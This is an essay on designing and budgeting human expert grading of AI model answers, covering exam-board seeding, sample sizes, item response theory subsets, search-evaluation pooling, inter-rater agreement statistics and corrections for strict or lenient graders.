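English exam boards mostly rely on *seeding* to monitor examiners, which *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2016) describes. Before marking starts, senior examiners pick some real answers and agree a "definitive" mark for each. The software mixes these seeds into an examiner's ordinary work without identifying them, typically at a rate of about 5%. If the examiner's mark falls within an agreed tolerance of the definitive one, they carry on. If not, the board may guide, retrain or stop them. The student receives the definitive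 mark in either case.

Ofqual adds that boards check examiners each time they log on, as well as at random. A board may also review the earlier marking of any examiner it has stopped. At WJEC, one of the boards, a stopped examiner must discuss the problem with a senior colleague and mark further test items before returning to live marking.

Seeding also works well for AI answers, and the cost is bearable. A rate of 5% would add about 5,000 grades to the example, which would take 1,250 hours and cost $125,000. Experts in the same field can share the same seeds, and the senior experts' definitive grades for them count towards the results. But 5% is low at the start. An expert who grades for ten hours a week gets through 40 answers, only two of them seeds, so a misunderstanding could last for weeks. It would be sensible to put many more seeds into the first batches and fewer into later ones.

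Choosing the tolerance is harder. Examiners marking physics questions in 2015 gave exactly the definitive mark to 94.7% of seeds, based on counts published by Rhead and colleagues. Most of those questions were worth six marks or fewer. Exact agreement falls steeply as questions carry more marks, and a page of legal or medical reasoning is much more like a long essay than a short physics question. An evaluator who set a narrow tolerance would stop competent experts over honest differences of opinion, but almost nobody would fail if the tolerance were wide.

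An expert's record over many seeds can show whether they are strict or erratic. Someone who grades nearly every seed ten points low is strict, while someone who grades half of them ten points low and the rest ten points high is erratic. Ofqual explains that when marking is on paper, an exam board may adjust the marks of an examiner who is off the standard but consistent, while it stops an inconsistent one and reviews the work already done. An AI evaluator could likewise add ten points to all the strict expert's grades. The Japanese bar exam study could have used such a correction. If several civil law professors had agreed on grades for a few of the answers, comparing those with the one grader's would have indicated how much of the low civil law average came from that grader's strictness.

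Rhead and colleagues warn that a seed with perfect agreement may just be a blank answer, which doesn't test the graders. For AI answers, useful seeds would include fluent ones with an error that is easy to miss, such as a citation of a real paper that doesn't support the claim.

For long answers, some boards also have two examiners independently mark a random sample. Under one system, the student gets the higher mark unless the two differ by more than the tolerance. Applied to AI answers, this rule would inflate every model's average and favour models whose answers graders disagree about. Under the other system, the second examiner is always senior, and their mark stands. The example has two grades for every answer, so the evaluator can compare each expert with colleagues without extra grading. Seeds are still useful because two experts who share a misconception will agree with each other.

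### Missing scores, odd scores and appeals

After the experts in the biothreat pilot finished, a script combined their scores into one spreadsheet and checked for errors such as missing values. Ackerman and colleagues then asked the experts to fill the gaps "as time allowed". A form that requires every score before the grader can continue would avoid most of these follow-up requests.

They combined the scores by taking the median for each answer on each scale. They then discarded any score more than 25% of the scale's range from that median (2.5 points on a ten-point scale) and took the median of the remaining scores. For example, if three experts gave an answer 2, 7 and 8 for accuracy, the median would be 7, they would discard the 2, and the new median would be 7.5.

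The rule moved medians by less than 2%, as expected, since a median barely reacts to how extreme an outlying score is. It also has two weaknesses that a larger project should avoid. First, if four experts split evenly and give scores of 2, 2, 8 and 8, the median is 5, every score is three points away from it, and the rule discards all four. Second, when experts come from different professions, the outlier may be the only one who knows the subject. A microbiologist who gives an answer 2 for accuracy may have spotted an error that three security specialists missed. It is worth asking why an expert gave such a score before deleting it.

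Ackerman and colleagues mention the Delphi method as an alternative that would bring the scores closer together but take more time and money. In a Delphi exercise, experts see a summary of the group's scores and may revise their own over several rounds. An evaluator could limit the expense by using the method only for answers on which the experts' scores are far apart.

Exams have another safeguard because people can challenge their grades. For summer 2025, Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* reports 389,730 requests for reviews of GCSE results, covering less than 3% of entries. An AI model's developer might also challenge a grade, but mainly when it looks too low, so the corrections would mostly raise scores. Publishing the answers with their grades lets rival developers and outside experts object too, but dangerous answers can't be published.

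### Hazardous subjects

In most fields, graders need to know the subject and have time. In a field such as biological weapons, the evaluator must also be able to trust them with what they read, because someone could use an accurate and complete answer to do harm. The evaluator therefore can't advertise the work on an open platform and send answers to whoever signs up. Few people have the right knowledge, since a good microbiologist may know nothing about how an attacker would operate. Background checks, confidentiality agreements and secure software probably put off some of those who do.

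A pool of 15 experts could handle 942 answers. To complete the example, each of them would have to work 1,667 hours, which would take more than three years at ten hours a week, and the five models would be long out of date by then.

A small pool also weakens the controls that exam boards depend on. The AP Reading can dismiss a failing reader with little loss of capacity, but an evaluator that removes two of its 15 experts loses 13% of its capacity, so it will be tempted to keep experts who grade badly. Senior experts who set the definitive grades for seeds are no longer free to grade ordinary answers. There may be nobody qualified left outside the project to check its work. A partial remedy is to reserve the small pool for hazardous answers and send ordinary biology answers to a wider group.

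### What evaluators should disclose about graders

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for AI developers, has 28 criteria, three of which deal with human graders.

| Criterion | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Who graded | Specific qualifications and any institutional affiliation | Number of graders, how the evaluator recruited them, and any training |
| How they graded | Content of the instructions and rubric, and whether grading was blind | Number of independent graders per answer, and how the evaluator settled disagreements |
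| Whether they agreed | A statement of whether agreement was high | A suitable statistic, or a reason for having none and a description of the disagreements |

A test earns one point for meeting a criterion in full, half a point for meeting it in part and nothing otherwise. The criteria include how disagreements are settled, because this can change the result. A majority vote may hide a legitimate dissent, and a single senior referee may have too much influence. The criteria also cover recruitment, because experts from one institution or network may share the same views.

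The standard applies to developers' reports on new models, so Ackerman and colleagues' paper doesn't have to meet it, but the comparison is useful. They state the experts' backgrounds and number, print the scales in full and explain how they handled outlying scores. They leave out the experts' affiliations, how they were recruited, the exact number of grades per answer and any statistic of agreement. The small shift in the medians doesn't show that the experts agreed, because medians can stay stable even when experts disagree widely.

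*STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that graders in a hurry may give superficial or inconsistent grades, but it doesn't require evaluators to report grading time. Reporting it would be useful because readers will trust the grades less if experts spent two minutes on each two-page protocol than if they spent twenty, and other evaluators could use the figure to plan their budgets.

Developers may leave hazardous details out of a public report without losing credit if they show those details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from it. They may also withhold anything likely to identify individual graders. In a pool of 15, a specialism and an employer may identify someone, so an outside body may have to confirm the graders' qualifications on the public's behalf.

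## Grading a sample instead of the whole set

An evaluator who only wants each model's average score can grade a random sample instead of spending the full 25,000 hours in the example. About 370 answers per model are enough to estimate a pass rate to within five percentage points. At two grades per answer, grading the sample takes 925 hours for all five models and costs $92,500 instead of $2.5 million.

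### How many answers to grade

Suppose experts mark each answer as a pass or a fail, and a model passes a share p of the time. If they grade n answers chosen at random, the pass rate in the sample will typically miss p by one standard error:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

About 95% of samples have a pass rate within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, so evaluators usually report the sample's pass rate plus or minus that amount, a range called the 95% confidence interval. For a model with a pass rate of 60%, grading 369 answers gives an interval of plus or minus 5 points, and grading 2,305 gives plus or minus 2 points. Halving the interval takes four times as many answers.

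The size of the full set doesn't appear in the formula. A sample's average is off when the sample happens to include too many good or bad answers, and good and bad answers tend to balance out better in a larger sample, however many answers are left out. The size of the set matters only when the sample includes a large part of it, since little then remains unknown. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the standard error by the *finite population correction*, √((N − n) ÷ (N − 1)), where N is the number of answers in the full set.

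| Answers in the full set | Sample for ±5 points | Sample for ±2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 270 | 700 |
| 10,000 | 360 | 1,870 |
| 1,000,000 | 370 | 2,300 |

The correction applies only if the evaluator is making a claim about these 10,000 questions and no others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from an endless supply of similar ones, because the aim is to measure an underlying skill. Under that approach the correction does not apply, and even grading all 10,000 answers leaves an uncertainty of about one point either way. Most people who read a score care about the skill, so 2,300 is the safer number to plan with.

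If experts give points instead of a pass or fail, the standard error of the average score is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of answers graded. With a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, grading about 384 answers gives a margin of error of plus or minus 2 points.

The evaluator should draw the sample before anyone reads the answers, and the experts have to grade all of it. If they skip 37 of 370 answers for being too long and 60% of the rest pass, the true pass rate for the sample could be as low as 54%, because all the skipped answers might be failures. That error is larger than the interval allows for. The interval also doesn't account for errors from a strict grader. Published intervals may be too narrow even for the errors they are meant to cover. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*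 (2026) cites a finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small, in which case a reported margin of 5 points should be 8 to 12.5.

### When the sample has to be larger

Scoring each subject separately multiplies the grading work, because each subject needs its own sample. If the example's questions covered ten fields with 1,000 questions each, estimating every field's score to within 5 points would require grading 2,700 answers per model instead of 360.

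Related questions make a sample less informative, which is easy to overlook. Experts save time by reading one case file and grading ten answers about it, but a model that misunderstands the file may get all ten wrong, so the ten grades provide less information than ten grades from separate files. Miller calculated the effect for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The correct standard error was three times the one from the simple formula, which makes the test about as informative as 1,000 unrelated questions. Drawing single questions at random from the whole set avoids most of this loss but requires more background reading.

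Rare failures need the largest samples. If 1% of a model's answers contain dangerous advice, a random sample of 300 will include none of them about 5% of the time. An evaluator who finds no dangerous answers among 300 can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%, or about 100 in 10,000. The upper limit on the failure rate after n answers with no failures is roughly 3 ÷ n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers with no failures. The usual standard error formula doesn't work here because it gives zero when a sample has no failures.

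### Comparing models on the same questions

Confirming a small gap between two models also takes many graded answers. Suppose model A passes 60% of the time and model B 57%, and each model answers its own random sample of questions. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap, and a 5% risk of announcing a gap when there is none, experts have to grade about 4,230 answers from each model.

Using the same questions for both models reduces this, because a question that is hard for both lowers both scores and leaves the difference alone. The variance (the square of the standard error) of the average difference is

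(variance of A's scores + variance of B's scores − 2 × covariance of the two) ÷ n

The covariance measures how much the two models tend to do well or badly on the same questions. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is half what it would be with separate samples, and about 2,120 questions are enough. Both models pass or both fail on roughly three quarters of those questions, so the difference between their scores comes entirely from the remaining quarter.

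Miller gives a much lower figure, 969 questions for a three-point gap, and suggests that new tests have at least 1,000. With the correlation of 0.5 that Miller assumes, pairing reduces the variance from 1/6 to 1/12, but Miller mistakenly uses 1/9. The corrected figure is about 727 questions. Neither figure suits pass/fail grading by experts, because Miller's example assumes scores on a continuous scale and no random variation in a model's answers. Detecting a one-point gap between models like A and B requires about 19,000 questions, nearly twice as many as the whole example set contains.

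When more than two models are compared, some gaps will look real by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and found that claims about their ranking hold up only after accounting for both the pairing of results by question and the number of comparisons. For the ten pairs of models in the example, the simplest correction divides the 5% risk of a false alarm by ten, which raises the number of questions needed by about 70%.

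Grading several answers to each question is a poor use of experts' time while other questions remain ungraded. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from very hard to very easy, grading a second answer to every question cuts the variance of the average score by a third, while grading the same number of new questions instead cuts it by half.

### Stratified sampling

To draw a stratified sample, the evaluator divides the questions into groups, called strata, and samples from each one separately, so that the sample can't contain too many easy questions by accident. The evaluator then multiplies each stratum's pass rate by its share of the full set and adds up the results.

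Suppose a model passes 90% of the time on the easier half of the 10,000 questions and 30% on the harder half, so its overall pass rate is again 60%. A sample with equal numbers from each half needs about 230 answers for a margin of error of plus or minus 5 points, compared with 369 for a simple random sample.

The most efficient division, known as Neyman allocation, makes the number from each stratum proportional to

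questions in the stratum × standard deviation of their scores ÷ √(cost of one grade)

Pass/fail results vary most when the pass rate is near 50%, so this rule takes more questions from the harder half, 134 compared with 87. The total of 221 is only about ten fewer than an equal split would need. Most of the saving comes from dividing the questions into strata, and sampling each stratum in proportion to its size is good enough when the standard deviations are guesses. Cost can matter more, because if one field's experts charge four times as much as another's, the rule takes half as many answers from the more expensive field, other things being equal.

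Strata only help if their pass rates differ widely. Stratifying by ten subjects with pass rates spread evenly between 50% and 70% would reduce the required sample by less than 2%. Stratifying by difficulty works better, but the evaluator has to estimate difficulty in advance, for example from the question writers' ratings or an earlier model's results.

### Small subsets chosen with item response theory

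Some researchers go further and pick individual questions whose results predict the results on the rest. They mostly use item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability from past results. *tinyBenchmarks* (Polo, Weber et al., 2024) applied IRT to language models in five steps.

1. Collect the results of many models on every question. For one test they had 395 models, and used three quarters of them to build the subset.
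2. Fit a formula for the chance that a model answers a question correctly, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − a × θ)). Here θ stands for the model's ability, b for the question's difficulty and a for how strongly success on the question depends on ability. In practice, θ and a are lists of numbers that cover several abilities.
3. Sort questions with similar values of a and b into, say, 100 clusters, and take the question closest to the centre of each. These are the *anchors*.
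4. Test a new model on the anchors alone, and weight each result by its cluster's share of the questions.
5. Estimate the new model's ability from the same results, predict how it would do on all the other questions, and blend this prediction with the weighted average.

Polo and colleagues used 100 anchors to estimate models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of about 14,000 questions, with an average error of about 2 points. For a model that scores 60%, 100 random questions would give an average error of 3.9 points, and reducing that to 2 would take about 380 questions. The anchors therefore leave about 280 fewer answers to grade per model, which saves 140 hours if each answer is graded twice.

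The first step is the problem for expert grading. MMLU has an answer key, so getting complete results for hundreds of models takes no expert time. In the example, getting complete results for one model takes 5,000 hours of expert time.

The second difficulty is that new models may not behave like the old ones. Polo and colleagues tested their subsets on the most recent models in their data and still found errors of around 2 points, but warned that a rapid rise in ability could cause larger errors. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) ran a harder test of 11 methods on 19 sets of questions. In one version, they drew the old and new models at random from the same group. In the other, the old models were the weakest half and the new ones were the best 30%.

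| Method | Average error, similar models | Average error, stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| 50 random questions | 4.8 points | 4.6 points |
| 50 anchors with the IRT correction | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| 50 random questions with a regression on old models' results | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| 100 random questions | 3.3 | 3.1 |

The regression estimates how a score on the 50 questions translates into a score on the full set, and that relationship doesn't hold for models better than any it was fitted on. For these stronger models, only one of the methods beat plain random sampling on average. It corrects its predictions using a random sample, an idea that also works with automatic grades. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a random sample of twice the size outperforms every method, even for similar models. Their averages don't quite support this, since the best method had an error of 2.7 points with 50 questions,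 compared with 3.3 for a random sample of 100. The conclusion does hold for stronger models, which evaluators most want to test.

Very small subsets are also unreliable for ranking models. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) found that when two models scored less than 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, no method of picking ten questions ranked them correctly at least 80% of the time. By about 250 questions, random sampling did about as well as the more elaborate methods. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) likewise reports that selection by IRT did not reliably beat random selection at any subset size tested.

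A subset can also rank models well but misstate their scores. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes subsets made up of the questions that best separate strong models from weak ones. These subsets ranked models in almost the same order as the full tests, but on MMLU they overstated accuracy by about 8 points because such questions aren't typical of the full test.

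IRT works better when the same system is tested repeatedly. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) used 574 past runs of a 519-question test for an AI agent that answers questions about data. With 100 questions, random sampling had an average error of 2.94 points, a fixed subset spread evenly over the range of difficulty had 2.65, and an adaptive test, which picks each question based on the results so far, had 1.97. She and Lin adopted the fixed subset because it was simpler to run. Human grading would make the adaptive test slower still, because each choice of question has to wait for an expert's grade unless the evaluator picks questions in batches.

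Even if the evaluator chooses a fixed subset at random, an unlucky draw affects every model that takes the test. *HoloCosm* (2026) compared ten random draws from each of three tests and found that the draws varied substantially in quality. Spreading the subset over levels of difficulty makes an unlucky draw less likely.

Other ways of choosing questions need no past expert grades. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025), in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, studied machine translation and summarisation, and favoured items on which the systems' outputs differed or their automatic scores varied. Human judges then needed only about 70% of the test data to reach the same result as with all of it. That saving is modest compared with a random sample's, but matching the full result is a stricter standard. The method also suits comparing systems better than estimating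 their average scores, because items on which systems disagree do not represent the whole set.

### Pooling in search evaluation

Researchers who test search engines have faced a similar shortage of human judgements for decades. In TREC, a series of workshops that began in 1992, people judge which documents in a large collection are relevant to a given topic. The 1999 collection, TREC-8, has about 525,000 documents and 50 topics, so judging every document for every topic would have required about 26 million judgements.

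*Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022) describes the method TREC uses instead, called *pooling*. Each search system returns a ranked list of documents for each topic. For each topic in TREC-8, the organisers merged the top 100 documents from each of 71 lists into a pool and removed duplicates. A person judged every document in the pool, and anything outside it counted as irrelevant. This took 86,830 judgements, or 0.3% of the number needed to judge every document for every topic.

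A new system may find relevant documents that nobody has judged and get no credit for them. To measure this effect, researchers delete the relevant documents that only one team found and rescore that team as if it had never contributed to the pool. *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) reports that this changed scores by an average of 0.8% for TREC-8 but 8% for a 2001 collection in several languages. *How Reliable are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?* (Zobel, 1998) found that pools rank systems reliably but probably miss many relevant documents.

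An unusual system can be affected much more than the average system. In 2005, one team built its queries from documents that people had judged relevant in an earlier collection. Its system contributed about 405 relevant documents that no other team found, and would have lost 23% of its score without them. Buckley and colleagues traced the problem to the size of the collection. As collections grow, documents that contain the words of the topic's title fill the pool and leave less room for other relevant documents.

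*On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (2020) warned that neural search systems, which match meaning as well as words, were likely to suffer in the same way. Voorhees and colleagues tested this on TREC-8 by running three neural systems and two conventional ones. People judged 3,842 documents from these and from older lists outside the original pool, and found only 158 relevant. The ranking of all 134 lists hardly changed. However, TREC-8 had deep pools and included searches that people had guided by hand, so a cheaper collection may not be as reliable. It is safer to judge the new documents whenever a system is added. In *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026), which used language models as judges, this removed all 19 ranking errors that the old rule had caused.

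Pooling saves work when different systems return the same items, but two models almost never write the same page of legal reasoning. It could still help with parts of answers that recur, such as citations or recommended treatments. If four models cite the same paper for the same claim, an expert needs to check that citation only once. Experts should still judge anything new in a later model's answers, because counting it as wrong would penalise models whose answers include correct points that earlier ones lacked.

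### The ungraded answers

A sample of 370 leaves 9,630 of each model's answers ungraded. At a pass rate of 60%, about 5,800 of them would pass, but nobody knows which. A developer can still use the sample to learn what tends to go wrong. A type of error that occurs in 1% of answers has a 98% chance of appearing at least once among the 370, though finding the other 96 or so cases means reading the rest.

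IRT estimates each ungraded answer's chance of passing, such as 70%, from other models' results on the same question and the new model's results on the anchors. This estimate is not a grade, because it would be the same whether the answer was excellent or nonsense.

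## How many experts should grade each answer

If only average scores are needed, it is usually better to get one grade per answer and spend the rest of the budget on grading more answers. In the last section, grading 370 answers per model twice each took 925 hours. Grading each answer once takes about 460 hours and still gives a margin of error of plus or minus 5 points. On the assumptions used below, the second grade would narrow the margin only to about 4.6 points. Verdicts on single answers need more grades because experts often disagree.

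### How often physicians disagree

HealthBench is a medical test from OpenAI in which physicians judged whether AI answers met particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these grades, which 186 physicians gave across 29,511 cases. Each case is one answer paired with one criterion, and 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders. Physicians marked the criterion as met in 77% of grades and disagreed with each other on 22.5% of cases.

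Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variance of the grades by source.

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Which physician gave the grade | 2.4% |
| Which criterion the physician applied | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

The 2.4% reflects differences in strictness, and the 15.8% arises because answers meet some criteria more often than others. The remaining 81.8% includes real differences between good and bad answers as well as noise in the physicians' judgement, because Borgohain and Mariathas's statistical model has no term for the individual case. They treat all of it as noise, which overstates the noise.

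The disagreement rate allows a rough correction. When two people give pass/fail grades, the variance within a case is half the rate at which they disagree, or about 0.11 here. The total variance is 0.18, so even with only two possible grades, disagreement between physicians accounts for roughly 60% of the variance and real differences between cases for the other 40%.

Very little of the disagreement could be predicted. Removing the seven physicians with the most unusual grades lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. No two medical specialties differed reliably. A model that used features such as answer length and criterion wording scored 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. Models that used the full text did no better than guessing.

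Missing information was the most useful clue to when graders would disagree. In a subset of 8,526 cases, other physicians had labelled the questions by type of uncertainty. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.4% where medicine had no settled answer and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. An evaluator can therefore avoid some disagreement by writing fuller questions, though these labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

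### Agreement and chance

Patwardhan and colleagues measured agreement differently for GDPval, where graders compared a model's work with a professional's. They scored a preference for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the professional as 0. For two graders with scores H1 and H2,

agreement = the mean of 1 − |H1 − H2|

Agreement between two graders is 1 if they choose the same side, 0 if they choose opposite sides, and 0.5 if one chooses a side and the other calls a tie. With three graders, agreement is the average over the three pairs, so if two graders choose one side and one chooses the other, it is 1/3. Human agreement averaged 70.8% over the whole study.

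Agreement was highest for the weaker models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that graders could more easily tell these models' work from a professional's and were less likely to prefer it. As models improve, more comparisons are close.

Chance agreement also explains some of the fall. Suppose two graders ignore the work, never declare a tie, and each pick the model at random 10% of the time. They will agree on 82% of comparisons, because both will usually pick the professional. If each picks the model half the time, they will agree on only 50%. High agreement on a weak model is therefore little evidence that people graded carefully.

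Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less. The HealthBench physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases. Two people who each randomly marked 77% of criteria as met would agree on about 64.6%, so kappa is only about 0.36 if every case is treated as having two graders.

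Patwardhan and colleagues did not use kappa because their scores are ordered, with a tie in the middle. A *weighted* kappa can handle ordered scores because it penalises large disagreements more than small ones. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) used one on ratings of news summaries. On a seven-point scale for factual accuracy, pairs of raters gave the same score 68.5% of the time, but the weighted kappa was only 0.50. Most raters gave a 7 so often that many of the matches could have happened by chance.

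Chance-corrected measures can understate agreement when the answers barely differ. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters scored how far AI models recognised a user's delusions over a series of days. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure, was 0.84 for one model but below zero for four models that never left the lowest stage. The raters agreed most about those four, but the scores varied so little that a few stray ratings pushed alpha below zero.

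It is therefore best to publish raw agreement, a chance-corrected figure and the distribution of scores together. Yet *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that only four of 14 medical studies with expert graders reported agreement at all.

### More grades or more answers

Suppose k experts each grade n randomly chosen answers. Let Vq be the variance in quality between answers and Ve the variance of the noise in a single grade. Averaging k independent grades divides the noise by k, and averaging over n answers divides everything by n, so the variance of the model's average score is

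variance = (Vq + Ve ÷ k) ÷ n

If the budget pays for B grades in total, then n = B ÷ k, and the formula becomes

variance = (k × Vq + Ve) ÷ B

For a fixed total number of grades, having more experts grade each answer makes the estimate less precise, so one grade per answer is always best. A second grade on the same answer reduces only the grading noise, while a grade on a new answer also reduces sampling error, which comes from the chance selection of answers.

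For example, Vq = 0.16 and Ve = 0.08 fit a model that passes 60% of the time, with graders who disagree on 16% of answers. The table shows how 1,000 grades could be divided with these values.

| Grades per answer | Answers | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.00024 | 1.5 points |
| 2 | 500 | 0.0004 | 2.0 points |
| 4 | 250 | 0.00072 | 2.7 points |
| 10 | 100 | 0.00168 | 4.1 points |

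In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved a similar result for a different task, choosing the better of two programs that sort items into two classes, when people's labels serve as the answer key. With a large enough budget, collecting one label per item gives the best chance of picking the better program. They also checked billions of combinations of settings by computer and found no exception for smaller budgets.

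If people label items correctly 80% of the time, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time. Using the majority makes the expected gap between the two programs' scores 1.32 times as large, and this factor can never exceed 1.5. Labelling three times as many items once each shrinks the random error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, which helps more. The theorem can fail if labelling errors favour the worse program, if taking a majority improves the labels mainly where that helps the better program, or if new items are expensive.

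In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated comparisons between two models, using five sets of ratings on subjects such as toxic comments and chatbot safety. When they scored each model by how often it matched the majority opinion, one rating per item or very few usually worked best. An exception was a set of tweets with 12 possible labels, where 100 ratings per item did best. These results mostly match what the formula predicts, although the paper seems at first to reach the opposite conclusion, that more ratings per item are often a better use of money than more items.

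More than ten ratings per item helped when the score measured how well a model reproduced the whole spread of opinion. For toxic comments, this score could separate the two models with 1,000 ratings in total, at 120 per item, while a score for matching the majority needed 2,500 ratings, at one per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) also found that as many as 100 responses per item can make results more reproducible.

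These results matter to an evaluator who wants to know how opinion divides, for instance whether advice offends a tenth of readers or half. They don't transfer directly to expert grading, because most of the raters were members of the public judging short texts, and in the simulation, the number of responses each model gave per item rose along with the number of ratings. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, criticise the usual one to five raters per item because so few raters miss the range of opinion, but they also recommend using more items when the goal is to match the majority's judgment. A hundred expert grades on one answer would cost $2,500 in the example.

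### When a second grade is worth paying for

The case for one grade per answer depends on new answers costing almost nothing, as in the example, where the 10,000 questions already exist and models answer them cheaply. If experts have to write each new question, a second grade may be better value than another question. With the variances above, this happens once a new question costs more than four grades, or $100 at $25 per grade. GDPval's long professional tasks are expensive to create, so using several graders per deliverable made more sense.

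Sometimes an evaluator cannot get more questions. With only 100 questions, the standard error is 4.9 points with one grade per answer and 4.5 with two. Adding graders cannot bring it below 4.0, because the error from sampling the questions remains. If the evaluator makes a claim about those 100 questions alone, that sampling error does not apply, and the standard error is 2.8 points with one grade per answer and 1.4 with four.

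More grades always make the verdict on a single answer more reliable. If an answer deserves five points more than the pass mark, and graders' scores typically miss the true value by ten points in either direction, a single grader will fail it 31% of the time. The average of four graders will fail it 16% of the time, and the average of nine will fail it 7% of the time. An answer that deserves 30 points more than the pass mark gains little from a second grader.

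The evaluator can therefore save money by adding graders only where they could change the result. If two experts pass an answer, a third can't overturn the majority. In the example, a third grade for all 50,000 answers would take 12,500 hours and cost $1.25 million. If experts disagreed as often as the HealthBench physicians, getting a third grade only for the disputed answers would take about 2,800 hours, cost $281,000, and produce the same majority verdicts as grading every answer three times.

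The evaluator also needs two grades on some answers to measure how often experts agree, but only for a subset of the sample. If experts agree 80% of the time, grading 200 answers twice will give the agreement rate to within about 5.5 percentage points and take 50 extra hours.

The same subset provides an estimate of Ve, which is half the average squared difference between two grades of the same answer. Statisticians call the general method *generalizability theory*, and *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, applies it to AI tests. The evaluator first uses a pilot to estimate the variance from each source, then calculates how many questions and graders are needed for sufficiently reliable scores.

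A better-designed task can reduce Ve without extra graders. Bologna and colleagues had six physicians judge 300 answers to patients' questions, with three physicians per answer. When the physicians judged each sentence separately instead of the whole answer, their agreement about correctness, measured by a version of kappa, rose from 0.74 to about 0.9. Agreement about relevance fell from 0.71 to about 0.3, probably because a sentence's relevance depends on the rest of the answer.

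Judging up to six sentences of an answer took 460 seconds on average, compared with 239 for judging the answer as a whole. But Bologna and colleagues found that ratings based on three sentences took about half the work and correlated above 0.8 with ratings based on six. Their version of kappa assumes that every score is equally likely by chance, so their kappa of 0.9 may partly reflect how many of the sentences were correct.

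### Strict and lenient graders

The formula treats grading noise as random, but a strict grader's errors all point the same way. More answers from the same grader don't help, as the civil law scores in the Japanese bar exam study showed. What helps is more graders. If J graders share the answers at random, and Vg is the variance of their strictness, the variance of a model's average becomes

variance = Vg ÷ J + (Vq + Ve ÷ k) ÷ n

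In HealthBench, Vg was 0.0043, so physicians' pass rates typically differed from the average by about 6.6 points. Vg was only 2.4% of the variance of a single grade, but it matters far more for the average of many grades. The next table uses this Vg with one grade on each of 1,000 answers.

| Graders sharing the 1,000 answers | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 points |
| 5 | 3.3 points |
| 20 | 2.1 points |
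| 50 | 1.8 points |

An evaluator with five graders would therefore gain more by recruiting another 15 than by having the original five grade many more answers.

Strictness can also be estimated and removed. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use the *many-facet Rasch model*, a relative of the item response theory described earlier. It predicts how likely a grader is to give a score of s instead of the next score down:

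log(chance of s ÷ chance of s − 1) = θ − δ − ρ − τ

Here θ is the quality of the answer, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion being judged, such as coherence, and ρ is the grader's severity. Raising ρ by one unit divides the odds of the higher score by about 2.7. The last term, τ, describes how the grader uses that step of the scale. It can help identify graders who rarely give scores outside the middle of the scale, a habit called *centrality*, which makes good and bad answers look more alike.

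They fitted the model to scores from 15 trained raters, who had judged news summaries from 19 sources for an OpenAI study. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale. Adjusting for the raters changed the ranking of the sources. A version of the model with no rater terms already swapped the sources in second and third place, so some of the change came from the method itself, but adding those terms changed the ranking further.

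The method only works if graders score some of the same answers, so it could not have corrected the scores in the Japanese study, which had one grader per subject. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five ratings per answer, but many of the summaries in their data had only one rater. The raters were still connected because they overlapped enough on other summaries. Similarly, an evaluator can pay for one grade on most answers and have all the experts in a field grade a shared set, such as the seeds that exam boards use.

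### Combining grades that differ

Averaging the experts' grades is the natural choice for a model's overall score because it keeps the information in every grade. A majority vote discards some of that information and can make the score depend on the number of experts. If 60% of experts would pass each of a model's answers, the average grade is 60% however many experts take part, but a majority vote among three would pass about 65% of the answers, and one among a hundred would pass nearly all of them. Majority votes suit yes-or-no decisions, but the pass rates they produce are not comparable between panels of different sizes.

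Taking the median is a compromise for scores on a scale. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, one of the four raters gave noticeably higher scores than the others on the main scale, and using the median largely removed the effect. But the median would also discount a lone rater who was right, as would the biothreat pilot's outlier rule.

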